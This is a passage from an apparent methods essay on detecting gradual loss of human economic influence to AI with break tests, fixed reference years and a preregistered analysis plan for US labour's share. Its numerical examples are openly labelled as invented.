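Because of trimming, an ordinary break search does not test dates near the end of the series. Andrews (2002), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, developed a test for those last few observations, which works even if there is only one. Chow's older test could also handle a short final period, but it required independent, normally distributed errors.

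Astill, Harvey and colleagues (2016), in *Tests for an End-of-Sample Bubble in Financial Time Series*, adapted the approach to look for bubbles in share prices. To use it on the last six months of a 144-month indicator, an analyst would:

1. Measure how far those six months lie from the earlier trend.
2. Make the same measurement for all 133 six-month windows in the first 138 months.
3. Report a change if the latest window is more extreme than 95% of the earlier ones.

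Autocorrelation affects this test less than most other tests because the earlier windows are autocorrelated too. In simulations with 100 or 200 observations, Astill and colleagues still found somewhat too many false positives, particularly with longer windows and shorter series.

A short annual series can't reach significance at the 5% level because, even if nothing has changed, the latest of 12 independent annual figures has a one in 12 chance (8%) of being the most extreme. In monthly data, if the pandemic disrupted an indicator for 22 months, those months appear in 27 of the 133 windows, or 20%. The latest six months might have to be about as unusual as the pandemic months before the test detects a change. The analyst could exclude the pandemic windows, but should make that decision before looking at the latest figures.

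The test shows whether the latest months are unusual, not whether the change will last. An analyst who runs it every month will also eventually get a false alarm.

### A steady decline that never bends

Suppose the people at an insurance company decided 80% of claims in 2015, and that their share then fell by exactly three percentage points every year:

| Year | Human share | Change from 2019 | Change from 2022 |
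|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 80% | | |
| 2019 | 68% | | |
| 2022 | 59% | −9 points | |
| 2026 | 47% | −21 points | −12 points |

Only a direct comparison of levels shows that people have lost 21 points since 2019. A search for a change of slope would find nothing at any date because the slope never changes. An interrupted time series fixed at November 2022 would find nothing either, because it also compares the later path with a continuation of the earlier trend.

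This could matter for the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. In one of their scenarios, labour's share of output slowly approaches zero while people remain prosperous and the economy grows. If that decline began before the analyst's data start and never accelerated, the analyst would find no break.

A break test can even make a continuing decline look like an improvement. If the company's annual decline slowed from three points to one after 2022, the test would show a significant improvement in the trend, even though people would have lost another four points by 2026.

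But the direct comparison can't show why people lost influence. Ordinary automation may explain the part of the decline that came before language models, or the company may have started selling simpler policies that need less human judgment.

### Which approach to use

The advantage of a fixed reference year is that every indicator has the same starting point. A reader can compare the 21-point fall in the human share of claims decisions since 2019 with the 8-point fall for loan decisions. If each indicator had its own estimated break date, the two declines would cover different periods.

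A fixed year also prevents an analyst from choosing a date to suit the result, if they commit to it in advance. The choice of year still matters, as the unemployment claims for computer jobs showed. An average over several years is safer than any single year because one unusual year affects it less.

An estimated break doesn't require the analyst to assume when AI began to matter. It can also show that a change began before its supposed cause, as with the shift in US occupations that began in 2021. Comparing only 2022 with 2026 would miss that earlier start.

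But the search settings, like a reference year, need to be chosen in advance. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* warns that two people who trim the same data by different amounts can reach opposite conclusions.

The date can also move as data accumulate, even if nobody revises the old figures. In the earlier example of a decline that begins in November 2022 and speeds up, the estimated bend gets later as the record gets longer:

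| Data end in | Estimated bend |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | June 2023 |
| November 2026 | January 2024 |
| November 2028 | August 2024 |

The true start is the same in every row. Using the estimated date as the end of the pre-AI period would move more and more of AI's early effect into the baseline and understate the total loss.

Neither approach can show what happened before a series begins. With a fixed year, the problem is obvious, because a series that starts in 2023 has no figure for 2019. A break search will still return a date after 2023, and a careless reader could mistake that date for the arrival of AI.

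The change since a fixed reference window is therefore the better headline figure, because it measures how much people have lost. An estimated break is more useful as evidence of when the pace changed and what might have changed it, so readers need both.

### A combined rule for labour's share of output

Labour's share of United States output is a good indicator on which to try both approaches together. Kulveit and colleagues regard its stability at around 60% as a sign of how much the economy depends on people. Before calculating any results, an analyst could register this plan:

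- **Series.** Use one published quarterly version of labour's share from the first quarter of 2005 to the second quarter of 2026, and state how it divides the income of self-employed people between pay and profit.
- **Reference window.** Subtract the 2015–19 average from the average of the latest four quarters, and report the difference whether or not the trend bends.
- **Break search.** Look for a change of slope, without a jump, that begins between the fourth quarters of 2022 and 2024. Set the threshold by simulation, with autocorrelation like that of the real series.
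- **Earlier breaks.** Also publish a search of the whole series with 15% trimming, to show whether the trend bent before ChatGPT's release.
- **Control series.** Repeat the analysis on the difference between industries that AI could affect heavily and those it could affect little, ranked by the tasks their workers did before 2022.
- **Placebo dates.** Run the same search at false dates, using only data from before ChatGPT's release.
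- **Log of counting changes.** Record every revision to the national accounts and every change of definition, with its date, and calculate the results under both versions where possible.

The restricted search is necessary because 15% trimming would exclude any change in slope after the spring of 2023, which covers most of the period in which firms have used generative AI. The wider search is still useful because a bend in 2021 would point to the pandemic or its aftermath.

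These invented figures show what the plan might produce. Suppose labour's share averaged 60.0% in the 2015–19 reference window and 58.2% in the latest four quarters, a loss of 1.8 points. Suppose also that it was falling by 0.15 points a year before late 2022 and has fallen by an estimated 0.30 points a year since. The old trend then accounts for about 1.3 points of the loss, and the steeper decline accounts for the other 0.5.

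Whether the steeper slope can be distinguished from chance depends on the noise. If the quarterly figures vary around the trend by half a percentage point, with an autocorrelation of 0.6, the standard error of the slope change is about 0.15 points a year. The 95% interval then runs from an extra loss of 0.45 points a year to a gain of 0.15, and it would be wider if it accounted for the search for the break date. Even with the date fixed in advance, an extra loss would have to be about 0.43 points a year to have an 80% chance of being detected.

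The analyst should then report that labour's share has fallen by 1.8 points since 2015–19, that most of this continues an older decline, and that the data can't yet show whether the decline has steepened. An analyst who used only the reference window might attribute the whole fall to AI, and one who used only the break test might report that nothing had happened.

If the search did find a bend, the next step would be to check the control series. If labour's share had fallen by 3 points in the exposed industries and by 2.8 in the others, a cause that affected the whole economy, such as prices rising faster than wages, would be more likely than AI. A fall of 3 points in the exposed industries and none in the others would be much stronger evidence for AI, unless the placebo dates produced gaps of a similar size or the log recorded a change of definition for only some industries.

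The analyst could also watch for later changes with a CUSUM chart of the distance from the old trend. The usual threshold of 5 is too cautious for a single quarterly series. With a threshold of 3 and only the lower sum, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 30 years if errors were independent, and it would detect a fall of one standard deviation after about six quarters. The strong autocorrelation assumed above would make false alarms much more frequent, so the analyst would need to raise the threshold or first remove the predictable part of each quarter's error.

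After an alarm, the analyst should check the log and the control series before announcing a break. Running a break test on the quarters that caused the alarm isn't enough, because those quarters were selected for looking unusual. Testing the next four quarters would be fairer, but it would mean waiting another year.

Labour's share also needs to be read alongside consumer spending, which Kulveit and colleagues note has stayed at about 70% of US output. If labour's share fell while consumer spending held steady, people might be living on savings, investments or government payments instead of wages. What they buy could still influence what the economy produces, but withholding their work would give them less power than before.
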